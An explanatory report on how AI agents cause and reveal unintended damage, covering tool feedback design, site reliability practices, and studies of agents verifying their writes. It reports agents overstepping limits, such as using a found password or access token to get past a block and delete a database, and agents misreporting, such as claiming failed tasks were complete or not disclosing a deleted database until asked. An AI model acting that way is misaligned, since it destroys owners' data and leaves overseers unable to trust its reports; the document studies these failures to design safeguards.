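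Some agents in the database study probably revealed damage in this way. The instructions for one job were to remove everything except five named tables, and the backup was not among them. An agent that deleted the backup and said so revealed the loss while following its instructions, probably without seeing a problem. In another trial, the database blocked an agent from deleting a table. The agent found an administrator's password in the data, used it to delete the table, and reported this plainly.

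An agent can also disclose what it hasn't checked, such as whether anything else uses a table it deleted. In the file-review study, agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8 percent of the planted defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent. The reviews admitted to be incomplete were worse, but the reader knew not to rely on them.

An agent's warning about side effects has to be specific to be useful. If an agent ends every report with "there may be unintended side effects", the owner can't tell from the warning whether the agent caused any.

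The formula can include this route by adding u, the chance that the report exposes damage the agent hasn't noticed:

```
P(silence) = (1 − d) × (1 − u) + d × (1 − r)
```

Suppose an agent detects 60 percent of the damage it causes and discloses 90 percent of what it detects. If its reports reveal no other damage, the user hears nothing about 46 percent of the total. If the reports also reveal half of the damage the agent missed, that share falls to 26 percent. The agent would have to detect 82 percent of the damage to get the same result through better detection alone.

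The value of u depends partly on whether the reader, who may skim a list of 59 actions, recognizes the important line. It also depends on how much of its work the agent can still see after compaction. A harness can avoid some of these gaps by attaching its own list of changes, which would reach the owner even if the agent ran out of turns before writing anything.

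## Tools that show what an action changed

When the shop's agent dropped `customers_tmp`, the database returned only `DROP TABLE`. Developers decide what a tool returns, and they could include much more about the consequences of an action. All the tool responses below are invented.

### Counts and diffs

The `rm -rf` command that deleted the shop's product photos printed nothing. A deletion tool could count the files as it removes them:

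```
before:  (no output)

after:   removed 1,906 files, 3.1 GB
           /srv/staging/build      1,694 files, newest 12 days old
           /mnt/media/tmp_upload     212 files, newest 6 minutes old
```

The last line would have given the agent a reason to doubt that the second folder held leftovers. Counts are most useful when the agent has a number to compare them with, as in the Windows case, where the script deleted far more files than the mirror contained. But a count can look right when the contents are wrong. The output would still have been `UPDATE 4812` if the migration had put every customer's postcode in the city column.

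A diff lists what changed, with the old and new versions. Suppose the agent wants to raise the shop's threshold for free delivery, which it last saw on line 41 of a settings file. Someone has since added a line higher up, so the threshold is now on line 42:

```
before:  Edited shipping.conf

after:   shipping.conf, line 41
         - carrier = northpost
         + free_delivery_over = 50
```

The agent can see from the diff that it has overwritten the carrier's name. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) found that edits located by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of files after a shift of one line. Edits that quote the text they replace fail with an error instead, so a tool that accepts only such edits would make this kind of mistake obvious.

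An agent can see a diff and still misjudge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors, had a hidden destructive side effect. None of four coding agents reliably prevented the damage. The paper also ran Claude Code on YoloFS, a filesystem that lets the user review changes before they become permanent. In one task the agent saw that two settings files had changed, read them, and decided that the changes were "expected validation fixes", but the user could still reject them.

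### Dry runs

In a dry run, a tool works out what an action would do without doing it:

```
before:  DROP TABLE

after:   DRY RUN: nothing has changed
         would drop customers_tmp (37 rows)
         other tables and views that depend on it: none
         programs outside this database: not checked
```

The third line is true, but it could mislead the agent into thinking that nobody uses the table. The label job is a script elsewhere on the server, and the database has no record of it. The fourth line doesn't name the job either, but it gives the agent a reason to search for one.

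A tool can't report effects in systems it doesn't cover, so it should at least state which systems it covers. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) gives its model a similar caution: "Thin feedback does not prove nothing else changed". Connections between records seem to matter. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorized writes about twice as often when the records depended on one another or spanned several tools, though this is only an association.

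Some actions have no useful dry run. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and can't learn how the other side will react without sending an offer.

The environment can also change between the dry run and the real action. A guarded write handles this by specifying which version of the record the agent saw, and the tool rejects the write if there is a newer version. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested protections of this kind by giving three models the same tasks, data and faults and varying only the tool interface. When a record or the agent's permissions changed partway through a task, the more protective interface reduced unsafe writes by 50 percentage points. Wang designed the tasks to trigger these faults, so the figure measures how much the protections help when a fault occurs,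 not how often they would be needed.

A simpler check tests only whether a command is valid. Althoubi's checker caught 95.8 percent of invalid shell commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of valid ones. It would not have helped the shop, because the command that dropped the table was valid.

### Receipts

A receipt describes the state that an action left behind. Suppose the agent wants to cancel Thursday's meeting:

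```
before:  {"status": "ok"}

after:   {"status": "ok",
          "meeting": "Weekly stock review",
          "dates_before": 12,
          "dates_after": 0}
```

The calendar tool's receipt shows that the agent cancelled the whole series, but only if the tool rereads the calendar after making the change. If the tool fills in the receipt from the request, the receipt just repeats what the agent believed it was doing, though it looks like confirmation.

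*UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes the request an agent sends, the change the service makes, and the result the task was meant to achieve. A receipt is good evidence of the change but not of the result. For instance, it can show that a message to an engineer is in the sent folder, but not that the engineer has read it.

In another of Wang's tests, tools returned false reports, such as a success message when nothing had changed. Giving agents evidence of the actual state reduced false claims in their final reports by 27.8 percentage points overall. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid these false claims. Such evidence may therefore help most with models that readily accept a success message.

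### Undo handles

A tool can delay permanent deletion and return a handle, an identifier that the agent can use to reverse the action:

```
before:  DROP TABLE

after:   customers_tmp moved to trash
         to restore it within 7 days: undo("op_7f31")
```

The handle wouldn't have shown the shop's agent that anything was wrong, but an agent that read the label job's error at five past two could have used the handle to restore the table, then run the job again before the warehouse opened.

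The agent has to keep the handle until then. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), makes the model responsible for carrying handles from one call to the next. If compaction drops `op_7f31` from the context, the agent could be unable to undo the deletion. A harness could avoid this by storing handles outside the context.

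Undo also cannot reverse every effect. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from external effects such as sent messages, which it can only delay, audit or compensate for. *Planarian* (2026) adds that recovery has to keep local state, remote state and the agent's context consistent. If a user restores a dropped table but the agent's context still contains only the `DROP TABLE` command, the agent has incorrect information about the database.

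Trofimov and Novikov describe two further problems. If a payment times out and the agent refunds it without knowing whether it went through, the shop may refund money it never received. And if a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it, the withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $40 is idempotent, but charging a customer $40 is not. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to one intended action. The service carries out each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result:

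```
before:  charge(customer 88, $40)                  → timeout
         charge(customer 88, $40)                  → charge B created

after:   charge(customer 88, $40, key "order-310") → timeout
         charge(customer 88, $40, key "order-310") → charge A, already created
```

Without the key, the customer pays twice. With it, the agent can tell that the earlier request went through, but not whether the amount or the customer was right. The key would not have helped with `customers_tmp`, because the agent dropped that table only once.

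Wang describes the underlying problem as two situations that look identical to the agent but have no safe next step in common. If a payment went through, the agent must not send it again, but if it didn't, the agent must. A tool can show the agent which situation it is in, as a receipt does, or make resending safe in both, as an idempotency key does. When Wang's simulated service made a change but its reply was lost, interfaces with such protections reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points.

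In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied repeated writes in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger recorded every action that took effect. When the reply to a write was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether the write had happened before retrying, and duplicated it in only 0.5 percent of runs.

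When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the write in 56 percent of runs, ranging from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the write was duplicated in 74 percent of runs. All six models did about equally badly in this case because the agent received only an ordinary success message.

Checking can't solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose a payment request times out at noon. It may be lost, or it may go through at 12:10. If the agent looks for the payment at 12:01, it finds nothing in either case. An agent that would retry by 12:05 if the request were lost will also retry by 12:05 if it is merely late, and the customer pays twice. Li proves the general result:

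```
a duplicate is certain if  δ > T + λ

δ = how long after the timeout the original request takes effect
T = the time within which the agent always finishes if the request is lost
λ = how long a change takes to show up in a read
```

An agent can avoid the duplicate by waiting, but only if it knows the longest possible delay. In a test with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking completed every action exactly once in 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted a key and the harness attached one, the success rate was 94 percent and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

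Making keys available brought most of the benefit. When every write accepted a key, four models attached keys in 98 percent of runs without help from the harness, and their duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

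In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs had a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of these runs, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain. This is partly excusable, because many of these agents had received no sign of a duplicate. But an agent that retried after a timeout knew that its first request might still go through, and it could have told the user.

### Checking before a retry

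Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined checks and keys in a wrapper, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. They consider four failure modes:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the service acts on the request, but no reply arrives in time.
- **Delayed visibility:** the change has happened, but a read still returns the old data.
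- **Partial success:** the service completes only part of the action.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because another program has changed the record since the agent read it.

The wrapper sends the first call with an idempotency key, without checking anything beforehand. If the reply is a clear success or failure, the wrapper passes it on. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then tests a postcondition, a statement that should be true if the action worked. For activating a customer, the postcondition is that the status is "active" and the activation date is filled in. The wrapper reports success if the test passes and retries with the same key if it fails. If the test is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and tests again, up to a limit.

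Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per condition. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. With the wrapper, the agent completed the customer task in every run, compared with 64 percent of runs without it.

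The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the prompt for the ordinary agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li reproduced the check-before-retry step and found that it helped much less when models were free to check for themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 did everything exactly once in 77 percent of faulty runs with or without the step, and Microsoft's weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59 to 62 percent with it.

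The published procedure also has a gap, because it returns any reply marked as a success without testing the postcondition. It would therefore miss a case where a service did only part of the job but reported success. Testing the postcondition after every write would close this gap but would add a read each time. Someone also has to write a postcondition for each action, and it will cover only the effects that person thought of.

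### Annotations describe a tool, not a call

MCP lets the developer of a tool describe it with four annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, gives their meanings and defaults:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can it delete or overwrite things, not just add them? | Yes |
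| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does it interact with outside systems? | Yes |

A harness might ask the user before running a tool marked destructive and skip the question for one marked read-only. But the protocol does not enforce these annotations, so a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The specification therefore requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

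Even accurate annotations describe only what a tool can do. A shell tool has to be marked destructive because it can run `rm -rf`, even when the agent only uses it to list a folder. A tool that deletes files has the same annotation whether the agent is deleting a scratch file or the only copy of somebody's thesis. The agent can read these annotations before it acts, but they don't describe what a particular call did. In March 2026, an MCP interest group's agenda included the question of whether to allow annotations on tool responses too.

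Trofimov and Novikov queried servers listed in MCP's official registry and examined the annotations on 98,291 tools from the 4,838 servers that responded. They found that 74 percent of the tools have at least one annotation. But one publisher accounts for 45 percent of the tools and set all four annotations on each of them. Among the other tools, 52.8 percent have at least one. Only 3.1 percent of all tools are annotated as potentially destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so the census doesn't show how many annotations are accurate.

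The census also shows that developers can use the annotations to declare a tool safe to repeat, but the annotations have no field for an idempotency key, a way to look up the outcome of an earlier request, or instructions for undoing an action. A tool can offer these in its own format, but an agent then has to learn each tool's format.

A wrong declaration of what a tool affects can be worse than none if software relies on it. *Atomix* (2026), a system that holds back agents' actions until they are safe to release, depends on developers to write these declarations. Declaring too little led to 66 violations of the system's rules in 200 trials, and declaring the wrong type of effect let through 17 irreversible actions. Declaring too much caused neither problem.

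Annotations also have to reach the model to influence it. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes EffectWorld, an environment that trains small models with tools that declare their effects. Kovalenko and Redchych found that these annotations often never reached the model.

### Long results, ignored warnings and old data

More informative tools take up more of the context. If each changed row takes 60 tokens, a full diff of the shop's migration would take about 289,000, more than a quarter of Claude Fable 5's context window. The tool could show ten random rows instead, but if three of the 4,812 were wrong, the sample would include one of them only about 0.6 percent of the time. Grouping similar changes is better:

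```
4,809 rows: address split into street, city and postcode
    3 rows: postcode left empty
```

Tool descriptions also take up space, roughly 55,000 tokens in a typical setup with several servers, according to Anthropic documentation that Wang cites. In Wang's tests, loading full descriptions only when agents needed them saved about 4,000 tokens on average, and the agents still found the right tools.

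Warnings are easy to add, but agents may not act on them. When Li added a "not idempotent" warning to the description of every write, the duplicate rate was 24 percent, compared with 22 percent without it. The rate rose to 34 percent when the statements about how up to date each read was were removed, so specific facts seem to have helped more than a general warning. People may also stop reading warnings if they see too many. In the census, 26 percent of tools have no annotations, about eight times as many as are marked destructive. A harness that followed MCP's cautious defaults would warn about every unannotated tool, including many that are probably harmless.

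Some safety messages make agents less careful. Li tested a guard with a message telling the model that any identical retry would be checked before being allowed. When a request was delayed, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help in 3 percent of runs with the guard, compared with 12 percent without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. The guard couldn't detect requests that were still in transit, but the model seems to have relied on it anyway.

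Reads that return old data can mislead agents in a similar way. When a reply was lost and the agent checked before retrying, it duplicated the write in 0.8 percent of runs if reads were up to date and 13.4 percent if they lagged. Across several faults, leading models duplicated writes less often when they had no way to check (13 percent) than when they could check with a lagging read (31 percent). Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator. Li's simulated operator always knew the truth, so the advantage of having no way to check would probably be smaller in a company where nobody is on call.

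A tool can reduce the risk by showing how old its data is, for example "no matching charge as of 14:01; new charges can take two minutes to appear". But the agent also has to know when to start counting. In Li's tests with delayed requests, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Nearly all had waited out the documented lag, but they started counting at the error, before the original request had taken effect. A tool that let the agent look up the request itself could have returned "still in progress", which would have shown that it was too early to retry.

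## Checks borrowed from site reliability engineering

A diff or a receipt covers only the effects that the tool's developer thought of. Engineers who run large online services also break things they aren't watching, and they have learned to watch the whole service while a change goes out. Google calls this discipline site reliability engineering (SRE). *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on the subject, attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in a live system.

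*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes one such outage that closely resembles the shop's. In March 2022, engineers removed a database field after taking every use of it out of the code. One part of the payments system received new releases slowly and was still running old code that needed the field, so customers couldn't complete their purchases. Searching the current code for the field's name would have found nothing, although a similar search would have saved `customers_tmp`.

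### Watching symptoms

Engineers first need a baseline, a record of how the service normally behaves. An agent that finds 30 errors an hour in a log after its change can't tell whether it caused them unless it knows how many there were before.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends watching four "golden signals": latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the service is to its limits, such as a full disk). These mostly measure symptoms. To set an alert for a cause, such as a missing table, someone has to anticipate it, while an alert for failed requests works whatever the cause is. Google advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes, but users usually already have the problem by the time a symptom alert goes off.

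How engineers summarize a signal also matters. Suppose requests normally take 50 milliseconds and a change slows 2 percent of them to four seconds. The median stays at 50 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 percent of requests finish, jumps to four seconds. If the change slows only 0.5 percent of requests, the 99th percentile also stays at 50 milliseconds.

### Releasing to a few users first

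Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it before deploying it further. The part with the change is the canary and the rest is the control. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20 percent of the requests it handles. If it receives 5 percent of the traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. An increase that small is easy to overlook in the overall error rate, so engineers compare the canary's error rate with the control's.

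Running the old and new versions side by side also controls for time. If a team switches everything over on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it can't tell whether a difference came from the release or from the start of the working week.

A canary has to run long enough to encounter the fault. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, the chance that n requests include at least one affected request is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose the shop gets 20,000 requests a day and sends 5 percent of them, or 1,000, to the canary. The chance that the canary has encountered the fault is 63 percent after one day and 99 percent after five. A very large service could handle that many requests in seconds, so canaries are less useful to small businesses, which may also be the most tempted to leave an agent in charge.

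Most of the evidence for canaries comes from companies' own experience. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Walcer and colleagues recall a change to YouTube's caching settings that engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless. The engineers released it everywhere at once, and it disabled the service for 13 minutes.

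### Going back first and investigating later

In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) advises engineers to decide before a release what they will do if it turns out to be badly broken. When a Google team has reasonable grounds to suspect a release, it restores the old version first and then investigates. Hilton warns against rushing out a fix on top of the broken release, because people under pressure make mistakes and can end up further from a working state. The shop's agent would be making a similar rushed fix if it created an empty `customers_tmp` to silence the label job's error.

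Walcer and colleagues also recommend identifying a simple action that can revert a risky change before making it, which they call a "big red button". One engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread from it.

After an incident, the team writes a postmortem, a record of what happened, why, and what it will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers include any data loss and any monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand. In a blameless postmortem, the team assumes that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had and looks for reasons that information was incomplete. This approach suits agents well. The apology in the Gemini CLI case assigned blame but didn't explain why the agent had no listing of the destination folder.

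### A checklist for dropping an index

A database index lets the database find certain rows without reading the whole table. Suppose the shop's agent is about to free 3 gigabytes by dropping `orders_phone_idx`, which speeds up searches for orders by phone number. No page on the shop's website searches that way, so the agent treats the index as unused. Dropping it loses no customer data, but it will slow any query that relies on the index.

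The shop has only one live database, so the agent can't drop the index for just 5 percent of customers. Instead, it can restore last night's backup on two spare servers, drop the index on one, and send both servers copies of 5 percent of the live database's read queries, discarding the answers. Google calls this "traffic teeing" and warns that it is less reliable for systems that store data. The test also shows that the backup can be restored.

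The thresholds below are illustrative. The harness, not the agent, applies them.

| Check | Threshold | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | The four signals and the results of every scheduled job are on record for the past seven days. | Don't start. |
| 2. Recorded use | The database has counted no uses of the index in 35 days. | Keep the index and ask the owner. |
| 3. Rollback | The saved definition rebuilds the index on the test server within 20 minutes. | Keep the index. |
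| 4. Canary | For 24 hours, the 99th-percentile query time without the index stays within 10 percent of the time with it. | Keep the index and report the slow queries. |
| 5. Live signals | For an hour at a busy time, 99th-percentile latency stays below 1.5 times last week's level and traffic above half of it. Errors stay below 1 percent and processor load below 85 percent. | After two bad minutes in a row, rebuild the index, then investigate. |
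| 6. Scheduled jobs | For 24 hours, every job finishes within twice its usual time and produces the expected output, such as one label per order due to ship. | Rebuild the index and alert the owner. |
| 7. Review | Checks 5 and 6 both passed. | Write a blameless postmortem. |

Check 5 runs at a busy time because many performance problems appear only under heavy load. It requires two bad minutes in a row because a single reading can fail by accident. Four signals over 60 minutes give 240 readings. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 21 percent. Requiring two in a row reduces this to about one in 4,000 if false alarms are independent, although real glitches often last longer than a minute. Frequent false alarms would be a problem because people stop paying attention to them. Google found that its engineers skim or ignore alerts that come too often.

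The 24 hours in check 6 follow Google's advice that a canary for background work should last at least as long as one unit of that work, which is one night for a nightly job.

### Finding damage that nobody predicted

Suppose a courier company's app looks up the shop's orders by phone number. The company's contract has been on hold for six weeks and resumes on the day the agent drops the index. Check 2 finds no recent use of the index, and the canary receives no lookups from the app. Once the index is gone, each lookup has to read the whole orders table. These reads push the database's processor to its limit and slow down the checkout page, even though the checkout never used the index.

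Check 5 catches this because it measures every request, so neither the agent nor the person who wrote the check needed to know about the courier's app. Checks 2 and 3 can't catch it because they only examine the index. Check 4 also measures the service, but only the part that was active during the test.

In the `customers_tmp` case, the website's golden signals would have stayed normal, because customers could still browse and order. Check 6 would have found the problem soon after two in the morning, when the shop had orders to ship and no labels. A baseline therefore needs to include what the business produces as well as how its website performs. Google similarly notes that only end-to-end tests can catch responses that report success but contain the wrong content.

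### DataTalks.Club

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website to AWS, Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that the agent advised him to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club's course platform. He combined them anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

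Grigorev had a new computer and had left the Terraform state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then decided that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS's tool.

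The command deleted the network, the servers, the automated snapshots and the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework. Grigorev discovered the damage when he checked the course platform and found it down. The agent did not tell him the database was gone until he asked where it was.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the later swap of state files caused the cleanup to delete the database. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after its deletion.

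### PocketOS

PocketOS makes operations software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was working in the company's staging environment when a login credential didn't match. Kaya and colleagues write that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the backups disappeared too.

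The two companies describe the backups differently. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complains that Railway kept them on the same volume as the live data and that one call could erase everything without confirmation. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which is that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that the company also had separate off-site copies. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

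| Practice | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Could have prevented the loss, if the agent had compared the resources Terraform would delete with those that existed before that evening | Could have prevented the loss, if the agent had looked up which service used the volume |
| Small release first | Could have limited the loss, if the agent had kept deleting duplicates one at a time | No help, because one call deleted the whole volume |
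| Service-wide signals | Would have revealed the outage within minutes | Would have revealed the outage within minutes |
| Rollback prepared in advance | Would have shortened the outage, with a tested backup outside Terraform's control | Would have limited the loss, with a delayed deletion or a separate backup |
| Blameless review | Could help prevent a repeat | Could help prevent a repeat |

At DataTalks.Club, the agent began with a fairly gradual method and then abandoned it. Terraform can do a dry run that lists what a destroy command would delete, and the course database on that list would have been a clear reason to stop. Walcer and colleagues advise matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the problem, and a few duplicate servers didn't justify a command that could delete everything in the state file.

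At PocketOS, an alert one minute after the call would have been accurate but of little use, because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, and since the incident the API does too. The same alert would now leave almost two days to undo the deletion.

The agent had bypassed a safeguard that Railway offered elsewhere. Google's *Data Integrity* reports that the company's most devastating sudden deletions came from human developers working on deletion code in systems they didn't know well, so it recommends designing interfaces that make delayed deletion hard to bypass. A token with fewer permissions would have been another safeguard. Abdelwahab notes that Railway offered such tokens, but the one the agent found gave access to the whole account, and Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

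Kaya and colleagues point out that in both cases a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data. Neither customer had tested that layer, and Grigorev didn't know his snapshot still existed. He has since set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### Versions for agents

Researchers have begun to adapt these practices to agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends that an agent stage a change, run a canary and validate the result before extending the change. It also argues that a test of such an agent should specify the warning signs, the rollback action and the allowed response time beforehand, then establish whether the agent would have rolled back. Most of the damage benchmarks described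 earlier don't measure this.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) introduces GuardedAct, which scores each proposed repair before an agent carries it out:

```
RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

RC    = confidence that the action can be reversed safely
B     = how much of the system the action could affect
B_max = the largest B among the actions considered in this incident
r     = how reversible this type of action is, from 0 to 1
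```

Actions that score above a chosen threshold run automatically, and a person reviews the rest. Based on 30 hand-labelled recoveries, r is 0.90 for undoing a configuration change and 0.10 for a restart. A restart that could affect half as much as the widest-reaching option scores 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.55.

The formula would be dangerous if someone extended it to deletions, because a narrow scope can compensate for irreversibility. A permanent deletion has an r of zero, but if it affects a tenth as much as the widest option, it scores 0.90, the same as a configuration rollback with the widest possible reach. A volume containing a small company's only database could easily look like a narrow target.

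*The CASE Framework* (2026) borrows the error budget, the amount of failure a service may have before its team stops taking risks. If an agent's target is 99.9 percent good decisions and it makes 10,000, its budget is ten bad ones. As it uses up the budget, people review more of its work. This suits frequent, minor errors, but the formula counts bad decisions without weighing their severity, so deleting a company's database could use up no more of the budget than a small overspend. It also counts only detected errors, so an agent whose damage goes unnoticed could gain more freedom.

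### Single calls and slow damage

Gradual release requires a change that the agent can divide and reverse. An agent can send an email to five recipients before sending it to 5,000, but it can't recall the first five emails. It also can't try deleting a single volume on a smaller scale first. In such cases, only a check before the call or a delay built into the service can help. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies canaries to updates of the agents, limiting the tools, data and number of calls available to a new version. It also notes that some effects outside the agent can't be undone.

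A script that corrupts only ten addresses a day would pass every check in the index example. Copying the database to other servers wouldn't help, because the copies would receive the same corrupted addresses. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved low-level corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

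Google uses validators, programs that regularly check whether stored data is consistent. Gmail's validators take no more than 24 hours to find bugs that create inconsistencies. In 2013, a problem in Google Drive that could have become an emergency needed only a routine repair because a validator had compared the service's files with its folder listings. However, a validator checks only the relationships that its programmer thought of, so it lacks the main advantage of a service-wide signal, which can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

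### Who reads the results

If the agent evaluates its own checks, it can misread them like any other observation. It might see that latency has doubled and attribute this to the lunchtime rush, much as Claude Code dismissed two damaged settings files as "expected validation fixes" in an earlier experiment. Google holds that software should interpret monitoring data and notify people only when they need to act. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared system that interprets this data for Google's canaries.

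A harness can apply the thresholds in the same way, but someone still has to choose them. If the agent chooses them, a mistaken belief about the index could lead it to leave out check 6. The owner or the harness's developer should therefore set the list of checks before the agent proposes a change, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit that list.

Even software can give a wrong result if the measurement doesn't fit the test. In Google's example, a 30-minute canary is evaluated by its errors per hour, so errors from before the release can make a good change look bad. An hourly rate can also make a bad change look good. If half of all requests fail for two minutes and the rest of the hour is clean, the hourly error rate is only about 1.7 percent, which an agent could easily mistake for normal variation.

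## How often agents check what they have written

An agent can check a small change with one tool call by reading back what it wrote, which is much less work than setting up spare servers and recording a week of baseline data. If the shop's agent adds a meeting to the owner's calendar, it can then open the meeting to see what the calendar stored. Agents usually have the tools to do this, but they don't necessarily use them without being asked.

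### A field that changed its name

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built three small services to test this: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each has two versions that differ in one detail, such as the name of a field or whether priority 1 means "highest" or "lowest". Real software has such inconsistencies. For example, the reference manual for the to-do service Todoist and two tools that connect agents to it differ on whether 1 or 4 is the highest priority.

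After the changes, a service gives an outdated request the same reply as a correct one, while ignoring any field it doesn't recognize or interpreting a number in the new way. But each service has read tools that show the stored state in plain words, such as "Highest" or "Tuesday", and a tool for searching the current documentation.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash first scheduled a meeting and correctly listed the participants under `attendees`. The service then renamed that field to `guests`. The user next asked for a meeting called "Security Review" with Grace and Erin, and the agent received a tool definition that listed `guests`. It wrote `attendees` anyway:

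```
request:  create event "Security Review", attendees: Grace, Erin
reply:    accepted
stored:   "Security Review", no participants
```

The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. One call to `calendar_get_event` would have shown that nobody was invited. Without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` and succeeded.

### Old experience and confident reports

Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models, none of them GPT, Claude or Gemini. Some agents had done an earlier task on the current version of the service, some had done one on the other version, and some had done no earlier task.

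In one set of tests, the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning. Agents without experience succeeded in 63 percent of these tasks, partly by guessing. Agents with current experience always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 23 percent. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 percent, with the highest rate in cases like the calendar, where the tool definition showed the change.

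Of the failed runs with outdated experience, 347 of 348 with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. In most cases the agent was probably unaware of the failure rather than hiding it, because it had never looked at what the service stored.

### Who reads back

The table shows how often agents with outdated experience read back the stored state after their first write, and how often they completed the task. The complete-documentation columns cover tools whose definitions list the current fields.

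| Model | Read back, complete documentation | Succeeded | Read back, incomplete documentation | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23% | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Inkling | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

On average, the models read back what they had written about 30 percent of the time in both settings, but that average doesn't describe any single model well. One model always checked and three almost never did. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling succeeded, it was because they used the new field the first time.

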